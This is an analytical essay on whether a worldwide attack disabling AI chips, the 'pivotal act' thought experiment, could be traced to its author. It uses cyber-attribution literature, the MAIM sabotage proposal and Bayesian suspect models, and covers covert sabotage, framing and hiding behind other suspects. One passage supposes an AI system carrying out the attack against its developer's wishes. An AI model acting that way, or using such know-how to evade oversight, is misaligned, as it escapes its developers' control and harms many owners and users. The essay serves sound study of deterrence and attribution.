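# Identifying who disabled the world's AI hardware from the capability the attack required

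## What would be attacked, and how attackers are normally identified

Some writers on AI risk have discussed, as a thought experiment, disabling AI chips everywhere in the world so that nobody could build a dangerous AI. One objection is that hardly anyone could do this, so other people could work out who did it from the act alone, however carefully the attacker had removed other evidence. Whether that is right depends on how much the attack's requirements alone reveal about the attacker. Investigators of ordinary computer intrusions face a smaller version of the same problem, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

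### The world's AI hardware

AI developers train and run their systems on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, along with custom designs such as Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. "Compute" here means these chips and the data centres that house them. The chips differ a good deal in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, counts as 2.3. Epoch AI put the world's total at around 20 million H100-equivalents near the end of 2025.

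Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI hardware at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought in more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, but the gap is millions of chips.

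OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, so ownership figures don't show how much they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in use at OpenAI, 1.6 million at Google DeepMind, 1.2 million at Anthropic, 1 million at Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. These add up to roughly 6 million, under a third of the world's stock. The rest serves other cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, and many smaller owners. An attack on AI chips everywhere would therefore mostly hit hardware that no leading developer was using.

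Disabling the world's AI hardware differs from damaging one data centre partly in size. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest single site in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI had projected to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents that July. That is some 5% of the end-2025 world total and a smaller share of today's. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the industry adds the equivalent of a Colossus 2 in roughly two weeks. Losing half the world's compute would only return the stock to its level of seven months earlier, so anyone who wanted to stop AI development rather than delay it would have to reach nearly all of the hardware.

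The hardware is also scattered. Epoch AI searches for AI data centres using satellite images and building permits, but in September 2026 the 86 sites on its map held only 44% of global compute, by its estimate. Its list includes large sites in Malaysia, Indonesia, Portugal and the United Arab Emirates. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that a second government can claim jurisdiction over a site through the company that operates it. While one owner and one police force would investigate a fire at a single data centre, a worldwide attack would have dozens of governments as its victims, several of them with first-rate intelligence services.

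The thought experiment is part of a wider debate about the "pivotal act", a single act that ends the danger of someone else building a catastrophic AI. People usually imagine carrying it out with advanced AI. "Melting all GPUs" became the standard example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI risk writer most closely associated with the term "pivotal act", offered it as an unrealistic example to convey how powerful such an act would have to be.

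### How investigators identify an attacker

Attribution means working out, and sometimes publicly stating, who is responsible for an attack. Investigators must first establish that there was an attack, since computers also fail by accident. That step would be quick here, because chips of different designs, with different owners on several continents, do not all fail together by coincidence.

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Herbert Lin, 2016) distinguishes three possible answers to "Who did it?": a machine, the human operator who started the intrusion, and the party ultimately responsible. In its invented example, an intruder takes over a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a hijacked computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. The intruder is George, a Chinese citizen working from Greece who belongs to a Russian crime gang. The head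 of the gang is a close friend of an officer in Russia's security service, who happened to complain over dinner about the San Francisco facility.

The machines are Karen's and George's, and the operator is George, but Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for Greece, China, the gang or Russia as the responsible party. Technical forensics (the search for clues left on computers and networks) can often find the machine. Identifying the operator is harder, because even a distinctive typing rhythm helps only if investigators have a record to match it against. Forensics may be almost no help in identifying the responsible party, which depends on motive, orders and political conventions about who is accountable for whose actions.

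One such convention, the presumption of state responsibility, matters a great deal for an attack on the world's compute. Lin gives the example of a warship from the fictional state of Elbonia firing a missile at an American ship. The United States would hold Elbonia responsible, and Elbonia would have to show that the captain had acted alone. Lin's reason is that, historically, only states had the means to build and use such weapons, so the presumption already rests on an argument from capability. It is much less clear how the presumption applies to computers, where private actors can do serious harm, and even less clear how it would apply to a private AI company with abilities that most states lack.

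Lin uses a scale of state involvement developed by the cyber-conflict scholar Jason Healey. It runs from states that cannot detect the hackers on their territory, through states that tolerate, encourage or direct them, to states that carry out the attack themselves. An AI developer's host state, which has legal and physical power over its staff and data centres, could fall anywhere on this scale, and rival states might not wait to find out where. After September 11, 2001, the United States took the position that harbouring terrorists was enough to make a state responsible for what they did, and the UN Security Council agreed.

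*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels of analysis. At the tactical level, investigators ask how the attack worked. At the operational level, they ask what the attack was, and form competing hypotheses about its overall design and the attacker's profile. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible, why, and what to do about it. Confidence tends to be lower at the higher levels. For example, a log file may show how an intruder got in, but it can't establish a motive. Sometimes political context or an intelligence tip prompts an investigation before any technician has noticed anything, so the work doesn't always start at the tactical level.

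At every level, investigators draw on much the same kinds of evidence:

- Forensic traces, such as network addresses, malicious code, language settings and working hours. American prosecutors noted that the servers of five Chinese military hackers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake.
- Intelligence sources: intercepted messages, informants, and monitoring tools that an agency had already placed in an adversary's networks. Tools of this last sort reportedly helped the United States to trace the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea.
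- Motive. Who gains, and who was in a dispute with the victim?
- Past behaviour, since attackers reuse code, servers and habits.
- Capability, or what the attack demanded in skill, money, equipment and inside knowledge.

Lin says that none of these is enough alone and that a convincing case combines several. Investigators combined evidence in this way for Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other American institutions that came to light in 1998. The digital evidence at first overwhelmed the FBI. A military team then added intercepts, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan report that the combined evidence allowed investigators to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

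Even extensive evidence can leave some doubt about who carried out an attack. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced a long espionage campaign to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, using network addresses, keyboard settings, the choice of victims, and the match between the hackers' resources and the unit's. Mandiant was highly confident but conceded, in a passage that Lin quotes, that another secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers might have been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

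How much effort goes into an investigation depends heavily on the damage. Rid and Buchanan observe that companies and agencies often leave harmless breaches uninvestigated because investigators are scarce. Nobody would leave a worldwide attack on compute uninvestigated, and the attacker would have to assume that many governments would be using every source on the list above simultaneously, for years.

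### Capability inference

Capability inference narrows the suspects in an attack to the actors who could have carried it out. The investigator starts from the attack's effect, judges what abilities were needed to produce it, and then asks who had those abilities at the time. Those actors make up the suspect set.

The best-known example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges at Natanz. Rid and Buchanan argue that its makers must have tested it first on centrifuges of the same model, which are expensive and hard to get. They conclude that few governments, and probably no non-state actors, could have done that. This argument would hold even if the programmers had made no careless mistakes.

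Unlike most other evidence, capability doesn't depend on traces the attacker leaves. An attacker can delete logs, route traffic through someone else's computer, or write code comments in another language, but none of that changes what the attack required. Hiding the traces well may even count against the attacker, since Rid and Buchanan treat skilful concealment as itself a sign of sophistication. Motive doesn't depend on traces either, but many people might want to see AI development stopped, and capability rules out those who couldn't have carried out the attack.

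An ordinary investigation tends to work through Lin's targets in order, from the machine to the operator and then, with luck, to the party responsible. Capability inference can skip the first two and go straight to a handful of organisations.

That shortcut produces a list of suspects, and unless the list has only one entry, the investigator needs some other way to choose among them. People other than an organisation's leaders may also be able to use its abilities. Rid and Buchanan advise giving more weight to the possibility of an insider when an attack needed proprietary knowledge that is hard to get. If only one company's AI could have carried out the attack, suspicion falls on the company, but an employee acting alone or a thief who had stolen the system would leave the same evidence.

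The Stuxnet reasoning is also hard to apply to the thought experiment because observers might have less evidence. Analysts spent months taking apart the Stuxnet code, so they could estimate in detail what the attack required. After an attack on the world's chips, observers might have little more than the dead chips. They would have to infer what the attack required from its effect, and the quality of that inference would depend on how well they knew the possible ways to cause it. If there was an easier way that nobody had thought of, their list of suspects would be too short.

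### Three meanings of "covert"

A "covert" attack can mean any of three things. First, the attack may go unnoticed. Stuxnet hid the state of the centrifuges from the staff who ran them, and after its discovery in 2010 researchers found that early versions had been around since November 2005. Second, everyone may see the attack but nobody can establish who did it, at least for a time. When a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, no one claimed responsibility, and governments had to make serious decisions while the culprit's identity was still in dispute. Third, the attacker may be known but not admit it. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 and acknowledged the raid only in 2018, but Rid and Buchanan note that in such a strike, Syria or a third party could recognise the Israeli air force from its aircraft and flight paths.

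An attack on the world's AI hardware could not be secret in the first sense, that nobody notices it. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, and they would notice within minutes. The objection about secrecy applies to the second sense, that the attacker could stay unknown. It does not apply to the third, because a government that everybody suspects can still decline to confess.

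## The argument that the attacker could not stay hidden

People debating pivotal acts online often claim that everyone would know who carried out the attack, usually in a sentence or two while arguing about something else. Most of them assume that the authorities would find the attacker, and move straight to what would happen next.

### Where the argument appears

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another researcher on AI risk, published a discussion of how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. One commenter asked whether Yudkowsky expected the team that melted the GPUs to have a major government behind it. Without that backing, the commenter expected the nearest authority to arrest the team immediately afterwards, confiscate its AI and make the team use it for other goals.

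Yudkowsky's reply didn't mention hiding. He said an AI able to melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, which would give its owners something to threaten people with. But he couldn't see how the world would realistically get into this position. He didn't expect the owners of any current AI lab, or their local governments, to knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. The least implausible case he could think of was Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind, forming a closed-off team or making an emergency pact with Singapore.

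The commenter doubted that a small state's backing would be enough. Many larger governments would want to seize the AI and the team, and Singapore would face great legal and diplomatic pressure for having destroyed so much of other people's property. The team might keep its secret until the act, but both of them seem to have assumed that the world would know afterwards whom to blame.

The replies to Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) show the same assumption. Critch, an AI researcher, argued against the idea that the first company to build safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) should carry out a “pivotal act” by using it to forcibly shut down every other AGI project. One commenter was surprised that people thought a team could do this without revealing that it had AGI, which the nearest state would then immediately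 seize. Another, replying on the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote that every government on Earth would consider the team an enemy, so the team would need an AI that could defeat all of their armed forces, or the governments would destroy it and rebuild the chip factories.

One critic of Yudkowsky's example did notice the assumption. In a separate online exchange, this critic predicted that people would treat the burning of all GPUs as terrorism, jail those responsible and carry on as before, adding in brackets that this assumed law enforcement identified them. The critic also thought that avoiding a public backlash would take so much secrecy and propaganda that the AI would need a good model of human behaviour. The example's defender hoped to do without such a model, because an AI that thinks only about a narrow physical task seems easier to make safe, and suggested protecting the team by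 other means, such as moving it and its AI to the Moon first.

If the critic is right, an attacker who wants to stay hidden needs a more capable AI than one who doesn't care. Fewer organisations would have such an AI, so the list of suspects would be shorter.

### The argument in steps

None of these commenters set out the whole argument. Written in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People recognise the event as an attack.
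2. The attack required an ability far beyond that of ordinary attackers.
3. Only leading AI developers, meaning those whose best systems are at or near the front, or the states that host them, have that ability.
4. Other people know roughly who these developers and states are.
5. So investigators soon identify the author.

The premises yield only a short list of suspects and don't show that anyone would soon narrow it to one name, so they don't fully support the conclusion. But a short list might be enough for the arrests the commenters had in mind, depending on who would make them.

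### Could the attack pass for a malfunction?

An attacker who wanted people to blame a fault could not disable every chip at once, and would have to work slowly or subtly. Yudkowsky's example seems to have moved in this direction. In *We should think about the pivotal act again*, Otto Barten recalls that the example was at first burning all GPUs, and later subtly modifying them so that nobody could train AI on them. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post about what happens if many people control powerful AI, says the first attack in such a world might not look much like an attack.

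The best-known proposal involving secret sabotage of AI is about individual projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, calls it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to Oscar Delaney's summary in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops an AI that exceeds people in every strategically important domain, so they will use force to prevent it. Each power knows this about the others and so holds back from developing such an AI.

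Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. Covert operations that degrade a rival's training runs are at the bottom. Open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres are higher up, and hostilities against targets unrelated to AI are at the top. Secrecy is therefore a feature of the small attacks, and there are good reasons to think a worldwide attack wouldn't stay secret.

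Even an attack on a single project might not stay hidden. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, points out that developers track a model's performance meticulously during training. They would plausibly notice interference long before training ended, and could then go back to the last good version. Still, a single company with a few bad runs might blame its own engineers for weeks.

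That explanation is much harder to believe when every company has the same problem. Any developer could repeat a training run that had worked the year before, first on its installed chips and then on spares from a warehouse. (One of Critch's commenters says companies keep such spares, so an attack would miss some of the hardware.) If the old run succeeded only on the spares, something must have happened to the installed chips. Engineers could then look for the same change in chips from different makers, and finding it would largely rule out a manufacturing defect.

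Slow destruction has a different problem because the world's stock of AI computing power grows by roughly a tenth every month. An attacker who destroyed a tenth of it each month would only hold the total level, and the average chip would die within a year. Owners who had planned on several years of use could hardly fail to notice. If the attacker destroyed chips slowly enough to pass for ordinary wear, AI developers would still have more compute each month than the month before.

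So an attack big enough to stop AI development would be recognisable as an attack, though perhaps not on the first day. The pattern of damage would also suggest an attack, since an accident would be unlikely to ruin AI chips everywhere and leave most other electronics working. A state that sabotages a rival under MAIM keeps its own hardware, but someone who disables AI chips everywhere must either lose their own or leave them conspicuously intact.

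Attacks at the bottom of the MAIM ladder may not keep the attacker's identity very secret anyway. The MIRI essay explains that one purpose of starting small is to give the other side a chance to back down. A government can only back down if it suspects sabotage and has some idea what the saboteur wants. Since the proposal mainly concerns the United States and China, the victim could easily guess who was responsible.

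### How much ability it would take

The better the known methods are, the weaker the case that the attacker must have had something extraordinary. The MIRI essay gives the most detailed reasons why known methods would fall short. The hardware is so varied and scattered that operators would probably identify an attack and interrupt it, if only by turning off the power, well before it reached all the chips. Even Stuxnet, which targeted one type of equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Missiles and drones would also have trouble reaching all the chips, and they are hard to use secretly.

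The essay also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which participants play out an AI race between countries. The American and Chinese sides have commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, but this only slowed the projects. The essay's author had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but concedes that the sample is limited.

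Whether sabotage works in an exercise depends on what the organisers and players find believable, so the games reflect their opinions and don't test what a real attack could do. The games do suggest how informed people would react to a successful attack. Because these people had believed that sabotage could only slow AI down, they would look for an attacker with abilities they hadn't known about, which in practice means a leading AI developer or a state.

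Observers might be wrong to conclude that a superhuman AI carried out the attack. If the world's chips shared a weakness, whoever found it might have needed luck more than a superhuman AI. The result would look the same from outside as if the attacker had overcome every kind of hardware separately. The MIRI essay's argument relies on the variety of hardware, so it is weaker where chips have more in common, and a few companies design most of them.

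To settle this, engineers would have to work out how the chips failed and judge how difficult each step of the attack had been. The most useful test would be whether a competent team without a leading AI system could reproduce the failures on a few machines in a laboratory. If it could, there would be far more suspects. If nobody could explain the failures, that would be only weak evidence of an attacker with unusual abilities, because the attack might have destroyed the evidence along with the hardware.

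The inference from capability also depends on how complete the damage was. An attack that disabled a third of the world's AI chips might have hit only the most common or worst-protected ones. Reaching nearly all of them, including those owned by militaries and by companies that had already been warned, would be much harder. The inference is therefore strongest for attacks that would stop AI development rather than delay it.

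### Who has the ability, and who knows it

One can try to measure how many organisations could have such an ability at a given time, but there is also some doubt about whether AI developers and their host states are the right places to look. Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI had leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation was developing one unsafely, but he disagrees that AGI developers should build them. If governments took his advice, a public body with no advanced AI of its own might hold the ability that, under premise 3, only leading developers would have. After an attack, investigators would have to consider that body and anyone who might have stolen or hijacked its tools.

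The commenter who expected the nearest state to seize the team kept the list short for a different reason, arguing that manufacturing is a bigger obstacle to a pivotal act than intelligence. A superhuman AI might design new machines very quickly, but people would still have to build factories, order parts, and find and fix mistakes, which would take years and cost billions of dollars. Only a company the size of Apple, Google or Microsoft could pay for that, unless the AI first made a fortune on the stock market. Meanwhile, rivals would wonder about the enormous factory, and technicians would get drunk and brag about their work.

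If the attack required new machinery on that scale, investigators would hardly need capability inference, because suppliers, building permits and former staff would lead them to the attacker, possibly before the attack. An attack using only software would leave no factory to find. The commenter thought such an attack would be at best a minor setback for the victims unless it physically broke their hardware, and doubted that anyone could do that across so many different products. Investigators would therefore want to establish, as one of their first steps, whether the attack involved new physical equipment.

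Outsiders also need a fair idea of who is capable of what. MAIM's defenders are fairly optimistic about this. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, predicts that national security establishments will be aware of the stakes and that even a country's allies will worry if it lets AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. Hendrycks has said that such a process, with thousands of AIs doing research, would probably take months and that rivals could detect it.

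The MIRI essay is much more doubtful. Developers themselves have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and better methods and tools can give a model new abilities after training. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance, partly by interpreting what its spies hear from the developers. The essay adds that some people expect AI-driven research to move too fast for outsiders to identify it and respond in time. A developer could then gain the ability to disable the world's compute while every other government was still relying on an assessment several months old.

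This would be a serious problem for MAIM, since a state has to detect a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. It is less of a problem for identifying who carried out a past attack. Investigators need to have known only that a company was a serious candidate for a breakthrough, not that it had made one, and a developer with thousands of employees and a visible share of the world's chips would be an obvious candidate.

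Investigators who reasoned from capability would, however, confidently accuse somebody innocent if the attacker were a developer nobody had thought of. A state might run a secret programme, or a small group might have found a way to build powerful AI with little hardware. The past record is the best guide to this risk. A complete surprise is unlikely if outsiders have usually known within a few months who had reached a new level of ability. But if companies or states have repeatedly turned out to have abilities that nobody credited them with, investigators should assign a substantial probability to a suspect they can't name.

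### From a short list to an arrest

The authority that the commenters expected to make the arrests has a much easier task than the rest of the world, because it only needs to find out whether somebody on its own territory carried out the attack. A host state can question a company's staff, search its offices and read the records on its servers. If five developers could have carried out the attack and all are in one country, that country's government can search all five. A foreign government with the same list would have to rely on intelligence or on the host state's word.

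Some of the staff would probably talk. Critch expects an organisation that plans to shut down its rivals by force to have trouble hiring, and its staff to distrust each other more as it grows. The plan would become known as people left for other institutions, and rivals would fear for their own safety. He was describing a company that keeps such an intention for years. A handful of people who decided on the attack a week beforehand would leave fewer witnesses, but their colleagues could still tell investigators who had been using the company's most powerful system.

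If the host state ordered or approved the attack, it won't arrest anyone, and it has a strong reason to keep foreign investigators away from the evidence. The prediction that the attackers will be arrested is therefore most convincing for a private team acting without its government's knowledge. For a government, or a company under a government's protection, the risk is that other states will work out from outside the country who was responsible and retaliate.

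Yudkowsky's Singapore example shows how investigators reasoning from capability could identify the right company but the wrong state. DeepMind is based in London and belongs to Google. If a small team there had made a secret pact with Singapore, investigators would suspect Google, Britain and the United States, even if their leaders had known nothing about it. In Lin's terms, the investigators would have found the machine and perhaps the operators, but not everyone who was responsible.

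Governments would also have to consider the possibility that no person had decided on the attack. An AI system might have acted against its developer's wishes, and the capability required would point to that developer whether or not it had ordered the attack. Only the instructions people had given the system, and the records of what it did with them, could show whether anyone had intended the result. The developer's host state might be able to obtain these, but other governments would struggle to.

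The time available to investigators depends on what the attacker wants. Yudkowsky's version of the act destroys the existing chips and also prevents anyone from building new systems with more than one networked GPU, so AGI development stays suspended until somebody lifts the ban. Barten objects that the idea pays too much attention to hardware and too little to people, and asks what would stop them from building new GPUs. The attacker would have to strike again whenever they did, which would give investigators new evidence and a chance to watch the attack as it happens.

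Someone would also eventually have to decide when AI development could resume, and under what conditions. An attacker who wanted a say in that decision would have to negotiate with governments, openly or through an intermediary, and the governments would want proof that they were dealing with the real attacker. An attacker who disabled the chips once and then stayed silent would be much harder to find, but would have no control over what people built next.

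## How far a rare capability narrows the suspects: probability and formal models

Investigators who know what an attack required can list those who might have carried it out, but they still have to decide how strongly to suspect each one. Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century result in probability theory, turns that decision into arithmetic. Investigators begin with a prior for each explanation, meaning the probability they gave it before they saw a particular piece of evidence. They multiply each prior by a likelihood, the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true. They then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 100%. The result is the posterior, the probability of each explanation given the evidence:

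Posterior for A = (prior for A × likelihood under A) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all explanations)

### Seven explanations for one outage

Suppose investigators first learn only that AI chips have stopped working at some data centres. They consider seven explanations. The culprit could be A, the developer with the most capable AI, or B, another leading developer. It could be a state programme, an insider in the chip industry, a thief who has stolen a developer's model, or any other attacker, from criminal gangs to activists. The failure could also be an accident. The investigators then learn that the outage is sudden and worldwide.

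The table gives a prior for each explanation and the chance that an incident with that cause would be a sudden worldwide outage. Every number in those two columns is an assumption chosen to show how the arithmetic works.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a sudden worldwide outage | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer A | 5% | 0.10 | 45% |
| Developer B | 5% | 0.02 | 9% |
| State programme | 15% | 0.02 | 27% |
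| Chip-industry insider | 5% | 0.02 | 9% |
| Thief of a model | 10% | 0.01 | 9% |
| Other attackers | 40% | 0.0001 | 0.4% |
| Accident | 20% | 0.00001 | 0.02% |

For A, the product is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. The seven products add up to 0.011042, so A's probability is 0.005 / 0.011042, or about 45%. Other attackers and accidents, which together began at 60%, fall to about 0.4%. The capability nearly rules them out, but A is still slightly more likely than not to be innocent, and the state programme alone is at 27%.

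Investigators can clear most of the crowd even if their estimates for it are badly wrong. If other attackers were ten times as likely to cause such an outage as the table assumes, their posterior would still be only 3.5%. The ranking of the remaining suspects is much more sensitive to errors. A's likelihood is five times B's, which fits if A certainly had the ability, both companies would use it in the same way, and investigators gave a one-in-five chance that B had secretly caught up. If they were sure that B had caught up, A and B would be equally suspect, at 33% each.

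The priors matter just as much, and in practice they may depend more on politics than on evidence. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* argues that uncertainty straight after a cyberattack encourages people to blame familiar enemies. If a government gave a rival's state programme a prior of 50%, taking the extra 35 percentage points from other attackers, the same outage would leave it 56% sure of the state programme and only 28% sure of A. Two governments could therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same facts and accuse different parties.

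### Whose chips survived

Suppose investigators next discover that only A's chips still work. Assume the chance of this was 0.5 if A was the attacker and 0.05 if anyone or anything else was responsible.

Odds are the easiest way to add a second clue. After the outage, the odds that A did it were 0.005 to 0.006042, or about 0.83 to 1. The new clue is ten times as likely if A is guilty as if A is innocent, so it multiplies the odds by ten, to about 8.3 to 1, or a probability of about 89%.

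A framer could create this clue by sparing A's chips. If investigators thought framing common enough to raise the probability of seeing the clue with A innocent from 0.05 to 0.25, the probability that A was guilty would reach only 62%. At 0.5, the surviving chips would be no evidence either way. But framing A would require more than the attack alone. Some leading developers rent nearly all their compute, so the framer might have to spare A's machines in buildings full of other customers' chips. If A were guilty, it would face the same difficulty, though it would at least know which machines it was using.

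A careful attacker could also avoid leaving the clue. If A's chips had failed with everyone else's, A's probability would fall from 45% to 30% under the original numbers, because investigators had expected a guilty A to spare its own chips half the time. A guilty A that understood this might disable its own chips to look innocent. Investigators who expected it to do so would learn nothing from the loss and would stay at 45%.

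Whether A would make this sacrifice depends on what it wanted. A company trying to get ahead of its rivals needs its chips afterwards, but one trying to stop everyone, itself included, from building dangerous AI may not. This clue is therefore least likely to expose the kind of attacker usually imagined in the thought experiment.

### When more actors have the ability

The 45% also depends on A being well ahead of the others. Suppose the attack happens later, when B, the state programme and the model thief each have the same 0.10 chance as A of producing a worldwide outage, and the chance for other attackers has risen to 0.01. The priors and the remaining likelihoods stay the same.

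The products now add up to 0.040002, and A's share falls to about 12.5%, the same as B's. The state programme becomes the prime suspect at 37.5%, followed by the thief at 25%. Other attackers, who had been almost ruled out because the capability is rare, are back at 10%. Even if only A's chips survived, A's share would reach just 59%.

A's product is still 0.005, but A, B, the state and the thief now have the same likelihood, so the capability no longer helps investigators choose among them, and their ranking depends entirely on the priors. Investigators would need to know who had the ability on the day of the attack. The length of the leader's capability lead matters a great deal, because an ability that was rare that day might be common by the time the investigation finished.

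### The suspect nobody listed

Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the explanations on the list. If the true attacker isn't on it, the calculation still produces confident-looking numbers for everyone else. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) argues that deciding what is possible is the only major challenge in assigning probabilities, and that it tends to be much harder than it looks. Under its approach, someone who distinguishes only two possibilities, that the sun will rise tomorrow and that it won't, must give each a probability of one half. The calculation is correct, but the two possibilities leave out nearly everything people know about the sun.

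One remedy is to include "somebody we haven't thought of" among the suspects. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) takes this approach to a theory of undiscovered particles. Its model includes "unconceived alternatives", explanations that no physicist has yet proposed, and assigns them a modest probability based on past experience in similar contexts. A pessimist about the theory gives these alternatives a higher probability than an optimist does.

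In the example of the outage, a small allowance of this kind can grow large. If investigators move five points from other attackers to an unlisted author who is as likely as A to cause a worldwide outage, that author ends up at 31%, level with A. With only one point, the unlisted author ends up at 8% and A at about 42%. The allowance grows because the outage requires a rare ability that this hypothetical author is assumed to have. That likelihood is a guess, since investigators can't say much about the abilities of someone they have never heard of. At a tenth of A's likelihood, an unlisted author given five points would end up at about 4%.

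*On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* rejects the remedy, arguing that nobody can define the class of all conceivable theories, so a theory can have a probability only within a stated list. On this view, investigators should say only that A is 45% likely to be guilty if the culprit is one of the seven.

That may be the more honest statement, but a government considering retaliation can't wait for a complete list. It has to act as if it had some view on how likely an unknown culprit is.

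An unseen party can also matter when the culprit is certain. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, studies an agent that has found another agent and can attack it, cooperate with it or leave it alone, but doesn't know whether others are around. Dam proves that the option that is best if nobody else acts is guaranteed to stay best, whatever else the agent believes, only if the agent puts the chance of an unseen party acting at or below a threshold, which is always less than one half. For example, an unseen party might help an agent that holds back and attack one that strikes.

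In Dam's example, the agent faces a known aggressor, and striking is best if nobody else is there. The threshold is about 45% when the agent looks two steps ahead and 4% when it looks two hundred steps ahead. These are worst-case results, so striking may still be best above the threshold, but the case for it then needs some assumption about the unseen parties. A government about to retaliate against A would face the same uncertainty about third parties, as well as the risk that A was innocent. The comparison is loose, since Dam's paper isn't about attribution.

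### Why great anonymous attacks are rare

Investigators look harder for evidence after a worse attack, and attackers know it, whereas the discussion so far has treated the amount of evidence as fixed. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, included this effect in a formal model in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) to explain why anonymous cyberattacks are common against low-value targets but rare against high-value ones.

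In Lindsay's model, the attacker weighs a target's value against the cost of breaking in and the risk of punishment, while the defender weighs what is at stake against the cost of finding the attacker and responding. Lindsay assumes that these costs vary with the target's value. Valuable targets tend to be better protected, and an ambitious intruder must keep up a more elaborate deception, which creates more chances for a revealing mistake. Defenders are also more willing and able to pay for attribution when the stakes are high, and Lindsay suggests that the cost of attribution and response may even decline with scale.

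A simpler example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose that finding and punishing an attacker costs the victim 10 units plus a tenth of the target's value, and that the victim does so only if the target is worth more than this cost. The victim would not spend 10.5 units to pursue an attack on a target worth 5, but would spend 20 to pursue an attack on one worth 100. The threshold is a value of about 11, so attackers who fear punishment will keep to targets worth less than that.

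The outcome depends on how the cost of a response grows with the target's value. If the cost were the square of that value, divided by 50, the victim would punish an attack on the target worth 5, at a cost of 0.5, but not an attack on the target worth 100, because a response would cost 200. A government could face costs like these if its suspect were a nuclear power, or a company whose AI had just overcome the defences of every data centre in the world. The victims of the largest attack might then be very willing to identify the attacker but reluctant to punish it.

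On Lindsay's account, the many unsolved minor intrusions are poor evidence that someone could attack the world's compute and stay hidden. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, reaches a similar view and adds that as attacks get more severe, victims become more determined to punish them and fewer actors are capable of carrying them out. He also warns that the historical record will understate how often deterrence works, because prevented attacks leave no cases to study.

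### Hiding behind the prime suspect

Lindsay's model concerns how much a victim will spend on attribution. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) focuses on what happens when the evidence may point to the wrong attacker. Its model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all the available evidence about whether there was an attack and who was behind it, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

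Because the signal is imperfect, the defender may miss a real attack, perceive one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. Each attacker privately knows how much it would gain from attacking, on a scale where it loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y, which is less than 1, by retaliating against the guilty party. Retaliating against an innocent party brings the same gain but also a loss of 1, so the defender loses overall.

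The defender uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each attacker is guilty, and retaliates against anyone whose probability exceeds 1 − y. If y is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75% sure. In the outage example, this defender would not retaliate against A at 45%, but would after learning that only A's chips had survived, which raises the probability to 89%.

The main result is that attackers can hide behind one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any sign of an attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less risk, so they attack more often too. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga says that once the United States expects attacks from Russia, "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia".

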